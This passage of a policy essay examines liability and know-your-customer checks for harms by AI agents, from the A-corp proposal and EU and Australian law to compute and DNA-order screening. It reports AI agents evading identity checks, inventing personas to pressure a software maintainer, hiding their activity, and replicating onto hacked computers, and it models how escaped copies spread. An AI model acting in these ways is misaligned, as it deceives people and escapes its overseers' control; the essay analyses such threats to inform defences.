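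Courts could instead raise damages to make up for the low chance that victims identify the deployer. If victims identify one deployer in ten, a court could charge that one ten times the loss. In theory this restores the incentive to take care, but the deployer unlucky enough to be found also has to pay for those who weren't, and she usually can't.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues begin with a homeowner in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Nobody claims the agent named in the logs, and some of the others no longer exist.

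Arbel and colleagues describe "thin identity", which ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acted. They compare this to KYC in banking and think it matters for accidents as much as for crime, since a court can't consider whether someone was careless until it knows whose agent the AI was.

Thick identity is meant to sort AI models, copies and sub-agents into distinct, lasting actors, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the AI itself. The article illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each is happy as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat them as one actor.

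They argue that thick identity is necessary because holding humans liable won't be enough. Some principals live abroad, have died or can't pay. Even a principal who can pay and is within reach of the courts often lacks the information to prevent the harm. They compare this with a shop employee who attacks someone. The shop may be partly responsible, but it would be absurd if the law could punish only the shop, because the employee knew what he was planning and could easily have stopped himself. A deployer doesn't know exactly what goals its agent has picked up in training, and watching every step would cancel the benefit of using an agent.

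### A company run by AIs

Their solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. For the bookkeeper it might work like this:

1. She registers an A-corp, discloses that she owns it and puts some money in.
2. Her main agent gets a secret key that lets it act for the company. It can give sub-agents more limited credentials, for example to read invoices but spend nothing.
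3. At the supplier's portal, an agent signs its request. The portal checks the signature against a national registry, which could also list what that key may do.
4. If an agent breaks in using the company's credentials, the law treats the break-in as the company's act. The company can't plead that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. The supplier can sue the company, and investigators can trace the credential to its owner.

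Much of the A-corp design resembles the agent IDs that other researchers have proposed, but an A-corp also holds money that the AI can lose. Any agent needs money and computing power to act, so Arbel and colleagues expect the agent with the master key to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. Companies that share control with the wrong AIs will waste their assets and close. The survivors should therefore behave like single actors with coherent goals, and no regulator has to work out which AIs belong together.

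The article argues that A-corps would attract some users but that the law should eventually require them for agents acting in public. Accident victims never chose to deal with the agent, so they could not ask for its credentials. Some agents will lie about their identity, and some businesses would prefer not to check. Businesses and platforms would therefore have a duty to check the credentials of agents they deal with, much as banks check customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, which could expose even the supplier to claims from its own two hundred customers. The business would normally see only the A-corp's credential, and the owner's identity would be revealed only if investigators required it. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

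Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. One is that they treat software as though it had human desires and fears. They reply that their argument depends only on how an agent behaves. An agent that pursues a goal will tend to avoid whatever stops it from reaching that goal, whether or not it feels anything.

A second worry is that an AI might behave well until it has enough power to turn on people, and that A-corps would help it accumulate that power. The paper argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. It adds that a lawful route to resources makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from the legal order would help defend it. This is persuasive for AIs that courts can still overpower, but the worry is about AIs that have become too powerful for courts to control.

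The last objection is that successful A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and people would keep the vote.

For accidents like the bookkeeper's, the proposal has a more ordinary weakness, which is that Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability. An owner would normally lose only what she put into the company, so if she puts in 100, she is back in the table's "Never" row. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have given a company too little money, and Arbel and colleagues would expand owners' liability if experience showed the need. A minimum-capital or insurance rule would address the problem more directly.

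The AI might not respond to the penalty either. In an online simulation, language models adjusted their behaviour when legal payoffs changed, but that shows only that a model can take account of a penalty it is aware of. In Anthropic's hacking tests, models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and a fine can't deter an agent that has convinced itself it is doing nothing wrong. An agent with a ten-minute task may also have no use for the company's money once the task is done.

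### The law in Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act already divides duties between the companies that supply AI systems and those that deploy them. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* describes obligations on both for "high-risk" systems, in areas such as risk management and transparency. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days AI companies typically keep theirs.

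Those duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law passed in 2026 moved the start date for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. The supplier's own duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, is in a later chapter, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027 because it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are delayed. A separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market.

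The deployer duties would not apply to the bookkeeper even in 2028, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not fetching invoices.

The amending law set a start date of 2 December 2026 for two new bans on AI that generates or manipulates certain abusive material. The bans treat innocent deployers differently from suppliers. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, suppliers need reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse, while a deployer breaks the law only by using the system to make such material on purpose. If a system produces the material by accident, the supplier can therefore be in breach even though the deployer is not.

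Australia's plans focus even more on developers. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply to a company that develops a model "that engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation as an alternative or additional option.

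The review also recommends considering a deadline for reporting misaligned behaviour. AI companies currently decide whether to tell the government about a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The review further recommends protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing rules that limit how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. This protection makes sense if the developer is often the only one who knows about an incident.

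None of this is law yet. EconoTimes notes in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that the published review creates no new duty, and Dundas Lawyers, in *Office of AI announced by Federal Government* (2026), expects the government's AI bill in early 2027.

These rules require very little information about who customers are. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six obligations planned for AI companies, none of which concerns customer identity: security controls, risk management, incident notification, independent assessment, published safety frameworks and keeping up with new standards. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent itself. If a customer had run it, a prosecutor using the new offence would have to show whose model it was and what the developer had done to prevent the harm. The customer might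 be a useful witness, particularly if she had switched off a safeguard, but the case wouldn't depend on her.

A requirement to take "reasonable steps" could indirectly bring back identity checks. Australia is planning an offence for large companies that fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Failure to prevent modern slavery in supply chains* notes that a company could defend itself by showing it had adequate procedures. An AI developer preparing a similar defence might verify every customer because identity records look like evidence of diligence, even if the model caused the harm. Regulators could discourage this by saying in advance which steps count as reasonable for misalignment, such as testing how agents respond to failed logins.

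### Blame for the easiest person to find

Identity records make one person easy to find, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures despite having little control over it, which protects the system and its maker.

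In Arbel and colleagues' story, the FBI came to the homeowner's door because the house had an address. The agent that authorised the connection had no address, and nobody claimed the name it left in the logs. The bookkeeper is in a similar position. Her name is on the account, but her agent learned to work around obstacles from millions of training examples that no outsider can inspect.

Holding an innocent account holder liable for a misaligned agent's actions is unfair, and it wastes the deterrent. If courts always stop at the account holder, the developer's only financial incentive to make the agent safer is what customers will pay for a safer product. Courts sometimes spread responsibility when they can't tell who did something. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test couldn't distinguish between identical twins and neither would admit to being the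 father. The court ordered both to pay child support, which was unfair to the innocent twin and wasted some of the deterrent on him. Making the deployer and developer jointly liable would be a similar compromise, but it would at least give the developer a reason to make the agent safer.

Records can also clear an innocent user if they include her prompt, the permissions she set and the agent's log. Under a negligence rule, this evidence matters more than her name because she can use it to prove that she took reasonable care.

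So the objection applies mainly when identity records outlast the logs. Lawmakers could require providers that store customers' identities to keep their logs for as long as a victim can sue, although that would mean storing a lot of private text for years. A less burdensome option is for the deployer to save her own copy of the logs, as the EU will require in high-risk cases. A court could also refuse to infer carelessness from an account name alone.

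### Who could have prevented it

Lawyers and economists often recommend placing liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When an AI agent causes the harm, that could be the user, the deployer or the developer.

A user who is not also the deployer can do the least to prevent harm. If the bookkeeper's agent came as a feature of her accounting software, she typed one sentence and had no say over the agent's tools or permissions. She can avoid reckless instructions such as "whatever it takes", and a court could reasonably hold her to that. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". That is a fair demand on the company that set up the agent, but most users have no way to find out whether an agent is dangerous.

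The deployer, here the software firm, controls the agent's settings. It could give the agent a login that opens only one customer's account and make the agent stop after a failed password. The firm knows the job in a way the developer can't, and one change to the settings can protect all of its users. It is a registered business with a contract and a bank account, so the developer can usually identify it without inspecting anyone's passport. When the bookkeeper sets up the agent herself, she has the same control over the settings but much less skill and money.

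Unlike deployers, the developer can change the model. In the earlier example, the agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. If 10,000 deployers use it, a change in training that halves the chance to 5% saves 50 per deployer, or 500,000 in total. At a cost of 200,000, the change is well worth making, but no single deployer could justify paying for it. A developer with strict liability would make the change if victims could trace more than 40% of the harm to its model, whether or not anyone could identify the customer.

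Supervision by the deployer is still worthwhile after the change. If it still prevents six accidents in ten, it cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%, which saves 30 for a cost of 10. But the deployer now supervises only if q is above one in three, because she has less to fear from an agent that rarely fails.

Australia's government has largely chosen to hold companies responsible rather than users. The Attorney-General's Department describes a planned digital duty of care that "puts the onus on AI companies" to make their products safe by design. The reasoning behind the wider duty, quoted in Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*, is that online service providers are "best placed" to manage the risks of serious harm from their services. AI developers can also afford to pay, unlike most of their customers. Some critics think they can afford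 fines too easily. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by Bot Mutiny, wants their executives to face criminal liability because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". This is a serious problem if fines stay far below the harm, but less so if the company has to pay for the whole loss.

If the developer bore all the liability, deployers would have no reason to limit an agent's permissions, and the developer can't see whether a customer left one running overnight with access to everything. The developer might respond by refusing small customers or disabling useful features. Developer liability also wouldn't help much with an open-weight model whose developer is abroad or has closed down.

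A workable way to divide liability might be to let the victim claim from the provider first, and let the provider recover the money from a deployer who ignored its instructions. The victim would then only need to identify the provider whose model broke in. The provider already has the deployer's account and contract and, for a while, the logs. It could decide which customers' identities were worth verifying, since it would lose the money if it couldn't find them.

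## Identity checks when the AI itself is the customer

In nearly every case so far, the identity check examined a person while an AI did the harm. When a misaligned AI acts on its own and needs to buy something, a seller's identity check applies to the AI itself, and refusing the sale can prevent the harm. To keep running without a human sponsor, the AI needs computers and the money to pay for them, and for some purposes it might need physical services such as laboratory work.

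Claude Mythos 5 ran into identity checks on a small scale when it tried to get a PyPI account. The checks delayed it until it found an email provider with looser requirements.

Identity checks work against an AI only if it has to open its own account. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent decides it needs another server to finish her invoices and rents one through her firm's cloud account. The cloud company sees a verified customer who pays her bills, so it has no reason to refuse. The checks mainly hinder an AI that has escaped its deployer's control and has no existing account to use.

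### Checking who rents the computers

Proposals to apply KYC to computing power predate today's AI agents. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require KYC checks by companies that rent out AI chips. They were mostly worried about the Chinese military using American chips through the cloud, and about dangerous new models unknown to the government. But in a footnote they add AI agents to the list of possible customers. They describe a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and want providers to confirm that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

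Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into a total number of calculations. It doesn't need to see the customer's code or data.
2. It sets warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest starting near the amount of computing that trained GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, and reviewing the figure regularly.
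3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks its incorporation papers, directors and ultimate owners against government registries, and asks what the computing is for.
4. The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs might include a place on a sanctions list, an unclear source of funds, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need.
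5. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider ends its access. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer that breaks the rules.

The last step is the main advantage of controlling rented chips, because a provider can cut off access at any moment, while a government can't recall a chip that someone has shipped abroad. Cutting off access would be especially effective against an AI customer, which may be running on the machines it rents. The question about funding might also catch an AI, since a customer with no investors, staff or trading history would have trouble explaining where its money came from.

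Asking customers about their purpose would achieve less. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers find it hard to verify what customers say, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data.

The threshold is a bigger problem, because it is far too high to catch one escaped model. Egan and Heim designed it for training and left the computing that people use to run finished models out of the scheme. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose that one copy of a model runs on a server that performs 3 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Even if the provider counted this use, the copy would reach the threshold after

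$$\frac{2.1\times10^{25}}{3\times10^{15}} = 7\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 222\ \text{years}$$

and would set off the first warning after 111. A thousand copies on one account would set it off in about 40 days. So the full check might notice a large population of copies, provided that they all shared an account, but it would miss the early stage when shutting them down is easiest.

Egan and Heim also suggest a light check for every cloud customer, building on a 2021 executive order about verifying who opens cloud accounts, and the full investigation for only the largest customers. The light check would provide most of the protection against an AI buyer, but it would also affect far more honest people. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that customer checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. It also leaves open whether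 a provider could identify dangerous users by how much computing they use to run models, because heavy use may become too common to stand out.

### A refused customer can try the next seller

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expected buyers of computing power to do the same. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers KYC technically straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate across providers, because a customer refused by one company can spread its purchases over several others or over several countries. Each provider's records cover only its own machines. Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. However, nobody has systematically tested it against customers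 who disguise their work, and it does worse when customers divide the work among providers.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what it would cost a developer to train a large model unnoticed by splitting the work across many small sites. In his simulation, each site stays below the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the strictest registration limit he found in any proposal, and the sites communicate over consumer internet connections. Passing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would take about $31 million of hardware, and passing California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take about $3.8 billion. Because splitting makes training less efficient, the larger run would produce a model only about as good as one trained at a single site with a fifth of the calculations.

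Rahman's developer buys chips instead of renting them and trains a model instead of running one, so his costs don't apply to an escaped AI. The AI would probably have an easier task in one respect, because separate copies of a finished model can work without constantly exchanging data. But it would still have to pay for each machine, so two of the countermeasures Rahman recommends, tracking chips and auditing accounts, might reveal that many small purchases come from the same buyer.

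A hypothetical example shows why it matters how a seller responds to a suspicious application. Suppose each seller refuses an AI applicant 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is about 35% with ten sellers and 0.5% with fifty. An AI that can apply to many sellers will therefore probably find one that accepts it, even if each seller's checks look strict.

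Now suppose each refusal also has a chance c of leading someone to the applicant. If the AI keeps applying until a seller accepts it or someone catches it, the chance that it is caught first is

$$\frac{0.9c}{1-0.9(1-c)}$$

This is 47% when c is 10% and 82% when c is 50%. The calculation is too optimistic if sellers use the same verification service, since whatever fools one may fool them all. But it suggests that a seller wastes most of the value of its check if it rejects a strange application without telling anyone.

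Sharing those warnings is also complicated, because US competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, and they mention cryptographic methods that let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. They also note that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Enforcement matters for AI customers too, because an AI looking for computing power needs only one seller that doesn't comply.

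### Opening an account and paying the bill

Even sellers that don't check identity require payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels through which an AI system might come to fund itself. At the first, a human supplies the accounts and the money. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host or an identity-linked account, so someone can shut it down however much money it has. At the third, it can set up copies on new machines, and at the fourth, it can also revise its own methods when platforms act against it.

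Qu and colleagues call the dependence at the second level a choke point, and KYC has the most to offer there. An agent has no legal identity as a person, so it has difficulty using ordinary banks. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency, which anyone or anything holding the right secret key can spend. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that the issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) can still freeze selected funds. But they first have to learn which funds belong to a runaway AI, which again depends on somebody reporting it.

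Whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs is less certain. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. That score is too old to be a good guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The paper also points out that an agent can finish a job and still lose money, since a long task can cost more in computing than the client pays.

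Financial rules don't make clear who the customer is when software holds the account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, notes that KYC assumes a human account holder, and raises the question of whether the customer is the agent's deployer or the provider of its model. One option is to make the company that operates the payment infrastructure responsible for checking every agent on its platform. This would work better against an escaped AI than looking for a deployer, because a company would still have a duty to act even if the AI had no deployer.

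The company registration that Arbel and colleagues propose for agents would leave little room for unaffiliated AIs to do significant business. But they promise not to add identification burdens for people who act for themselves, so an AI that passed for a person would not have to show any credentials. And if the law recognised the AI-run companies they propose, passing Egan and Heim's test of whether a customer is a legitimate legal entity would no longer show that humans were running it, only that some human owned it.

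### How well AI systems get past the checks

The best-known measurement of these abilities is *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families and uses simulated versions of outside services where possible.

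The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the institute counted only the hardest versions. These scores are generous, because a model needed only one success in ten attempts at each task. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and choosing suitable machines, but they all failed the KYC task, which required getting past a simple simulated identity check. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the financial system without human help.

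The AI Security Institute expected scores on the KYC task to improve substantially with the next models, because the relevant technology had already advanced since the test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes rapid growth in the wider set of skills. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

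The 60% is an average over different skills and doesn't measure how well the models handled an identity check. But after more than a year of further progress, it would be unwise to design a rule that depends on models still failing as they did in 2025. A regulator should assume that leading models can pass a simple check at least some of the time. It is much harder to predict how they would do on a stricter one, such as a live interview or a call to a company's registered office. An AI could also get through with human help or by using other people's accounts.

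The AI Security Institute's own accident with Claude Mythos 5 gave better evidence about what models will try. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on another identity. Another agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had opened, and later agents found and used them.

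Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, though the institute can't yet be certain when the first agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is evidence of willingness to invent identities more than of ability to pass KYC, because false profiles on a software platform are much easier to create than a false bank customer. The defences that worked had little to do with identity. A maintainer looked at the code and refused it, and the institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. For sellers, the reuse of accounts may be more worrying, because many agents could use one approved account.

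An AI might also break into computers instead of buying access to them, and an owner who doesn't know about the intrusion can't check the intruder's identity. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports on tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Within a year, leading models' success rate at breaking into a vulnerable computer and starting a copy there rose from 6% to 81%. Models that people can use only through a provider couldn't access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. The targets had known kinds of weakness, and well-defended computers should be harder to break into.

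### DNA made to order

An AI could also try to buy from sellers other than cloud companies. If it were pursuing a biological project, it would need physical material and might try to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies already compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real organisation or researcher with a legitimate use for the DNA.

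US rules on screening have been indirect. The White House's 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. At the start of 2026, no general US law required DNA companies to screen their customers.

DNA companies can make a check effective more easily than cloud companies can, because there are fewer of them. Making long pieces of DNA takes specialised equipment and skill, while almost anyone with a few suitable chips can rent them out. In the earlier example, where each seller refuses 90% of the time, the chance that all refuse is about 0.5% with fifty sellers but 59% with five.

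The delivery of DNA also helps. A cloud server can start minutes after the customer pays, but DNA takes days to make and then travels to an address, where a person or an automated laboratory has to receive and use it. This gives the seller time for a second look and an investigator a place to visit. If the AI relies on a commercial laboratory, that laboratory can also check its customer.

Accepting the wrong customer can do more harm at a DNA company than at a cloud company, however. The cloud company can switch off the server the next day, which limits the damage unless the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, but the DNA company can't take back a parcel that someone has opened. Most wrongly approved DNA orders would do no harm, since turning DNA into a weapon requires much more than the DNA, but the worst outcome is an epidemic. This risk justifies stricter checks than would be reasonable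 for someone renting a server, even if resolving a question about an order delays an honest customer by several days.

For misaligned AI, the most important difference between DNA and cloud companies is that a DNA company can examine the order as well as the customer. Suppose an agent working for a university laboratory orders a dangerous sequence that none of its users asked for. The order passes the customer check because the university is respected, but the sequence check can still stop it because the result doesn't depend on who is ordering or why. Cloud companies have no comparable test, since an hour of computing looks much the same from outside whether the customer is running an accounting assistant or an escaped model.

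### How much time the checks can buy

The evaluation organisation METR considered in its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* whether AI agents outside human control could earn money, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale, which is a serious objection to expecting KYC to keep an AI out for good. But KYC can still be worth having if it delays the agents long enough for people to find and shut down the copies.

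Qu and colleagues describe this as a race. A family of copies survives if it can start new ones faster than people take the old ones down. Let r be the number of new copies that each existing copy tries to start in a week, b the share of those attempts that identity checks block, and t the rate at which people shut copies down. The population then grows at a weekly rate of

$$g = r(1-b) - t$$

Suppose r is 0.5 and t is 0.2 (both numbers are invented), and the AI starts with one copy and has to buy all its computing power.

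| Share of attempts blocked | Weekly growth rate | Time to reach 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 23 weeks |
| 10% | 0.25 | 28 weeks |
| 40% | 0.10 | 69 weeks |
| 60% | 0 | Never |

A check that blocks 40% of attempts causes a 46-week delay, which is long enough for a serious search. If the next generation of models gets better at passing and the check blocks only 10%, the delay shrinks to about five weeks. These percentages are for the whole market, so strict checks at the three largest cloud companies would help little if a hundred smaller ones had none.

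Reports to the authorities can matter as much as refusals. If warnings from sellers raised the shutdown rate from 0.2 to 0.3, a check that blocked 40% of attempts would stop the growth. At that higher rate, a check that blocked 10% would keep the population below 1,000 for 46 weeks instead of 28. A model that gets most of its applications accepted can still leave a trail of odd ones, so detection may remain useful for longer than refusal. This assumes someone collects the reports and can recognise the pattern, which no seller can do from its own customers alone.

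Identity checks are less effective if the AI can get computers without buying them. If half of its new copies start on machines it has broken into, a check that blocks 40% of purchases blocks only 20% of all attempts, and the delay falls from 46 weeks to about 12. The model also holds r constant, although an AI with more money or skill could apply more often.

The checks therefore cause the most delay for an AI of middling ability, which can run a business or rent a server but makes mistakes when it has to prove its identity. A weaker system would probably fail at some other stage anyway. A much stronger one could present itself as an ordinary small firm with steady income and modest needs, and sellers would not refuse or report it.

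## The case that the rules mainly add friction

A sceptic can accept that identity checks would slow down an escaped AI of moderate ability and still object to putting millions of ordinary customers through them. The bookkeeper's agent broke into the supplier's portal because of how the model behaves when a password fails, so the control belongs on the model. Identity checks burden every customer, although hardly any will ever have an agent that breaks into anything, and they miss people who download a model and run it themselves. They also fill databases with passport scans that thieves would want, and they let companies and regulators show that they have acted, which may reduce the pressure to fix the model.

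False assurance could make the checks do more harm than good. In the earlier example, with 20 points of harm from misuse and 80 from misalignment, a check prevented 12 points of harm from misuse. Suppose a change in training would remove 40 of the 80 points of harm from misalignment. If having the check made the developer 30 percentage points less likely to make that change, the expected loss would be 12 points, which cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, but identity rules in company formation, banking and online discussion have existed long enough to have a track record.

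### Whether the rule fits the problem

Legal scholars call the sceptic's first complaint regulatory mismatch. Guha and colleagues describe its simplest form as a rule that has no substantial likelihood of reducing the harm it targets. They want lawmakers to ask whether anyone could comply with a rule, and whether compliance would probably reduce the harm by a worthwhile amount at a feasible cost. They wrote about rules for AI systems and their developers, but both questions also apply to rules about customers.

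Their main example is a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and got worrying answers. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might achieve more than controls on chatbots. Models have since improved so much that the comparison is no longer a good guide to bioweapons risk, but it still makes sense to ask what a restriction adds compared with having none.

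Checking the bookkeeper's passport is a poor way to prevent the break-in, but it may help find her afterwards. Guha and colleagues complain that supporters of regulation are often vague about which harm they mean. A law that required passports "to make AI safe" would deserve that criticism.

A mismatched rule can also backfire. Guha and colleagues point out that much of what we know about large models comes from independent researchers and open-source projects, so a registration rule that burdens them could leave regulators knowing less. Identity checks could have the same effect if they deter a hobbyist who would have noticed that a model breaks into websites.

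A company can test its models and check its customers at the same time, since different staff do the two jobs. That is the usual reply to the case against customer checks, but it holds only if somebody enforces both controls. Administrative rules sometimes improve behaviour beyond the paperwork, and Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. But they also describe a US rule on reporting the results of clinical trials, which almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken, while officials avoided punishing anyone. A regulator with a small staff will be tempted to enforce whichever control is easier to audit, and counting passport scans is much easier than testing how an agent handles a rejected password.

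### Buying a company without showing a passport

The best experiment on whether businesses follow KYC rules tested firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company, which exists legally but does no real business, can hold a bank account or own a house. If nobody recorded who controls it, investigators who trace stolen money to the company can't trace it any further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, tells countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner. In practice, the firms selling the companies therefore have to ask for identity documents.

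For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in the consultants' names to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and, in nearly every version, which documents he would have to provide. The researchers randomly varied how risky the customer appeared. Low-risk customers came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Some of the others worked in government procurement and came from countries with a reputation for corruption. The rest were citizens of countries associated with terrorism and claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia.

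Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. These are the results for the international sample, which contained only a few American firms:

| Customer | Emails | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
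| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Firms were less likely to answer a suspicious customer, but those that answered rarely asked for more proof. Reminding firms of the international rule or the penalties for breaking it made no clear difference.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter laws. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report that the share of emails that led to an offer with no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. (They count 7,146 emails in the first round, slightly fewer than the original paper.) They warn against reading much into the change, because they searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry itself had changed,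 but it is hard to see any improvement in these figures. One popular reform of the decade, public registers of company owners, relied on people declaring their own names, and false entries got through, such as a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven" on the British register.

A sceptic would conclude that anyone can avoid the check by sending about ten emails, while honest customers have to get their passports certified. However, the failure was mostly one of enforcement. Findley and colleagues also found that firms in several countries that regulate them asked for documents almost every time. In the United States, which did not regulate these firms, 41.5% of those that replied wanted no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

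That makes the experiment less discouraging for hosted AI. A handful of large companies run the most capable models, and a regulator could send each of them test applications every month. Small hosting companies and resellers look more like the American firms that sell companies. Both rounds of the experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, but neither tested whether asking reduces crime.

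### What anti-money-laundering rules catch

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) addresses that larger question and concludes that the worldwide system removes less than 0.1% of criminals' money. According to his figures, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, criminals make an estimated $3 trillion a year and the authorities intercept about $3 billion. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount intercepted.

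The $3 trillion is the least reliable number. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that there are no credible estimates of the total amount criminals launder, which undermines any percentage of it. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings "cannot be definitive". But the cost ratio doesn't depend on the total. If criminals made only $1 trillion, the authorities would be intercepting 0.3%, and compliance would still cost a hundred times as much as the authorities recovered.

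A better objection is that seized money is the wrong measure of success. McKenzie argues in an essay on banking rules that the aim is to reduce crime at the margins, and that KYC can help even when banks know their customers badly. On Pol's figures, the rules would have to prevent almost $300 billion of harm a year, beyond the money seized, to cover their cost.

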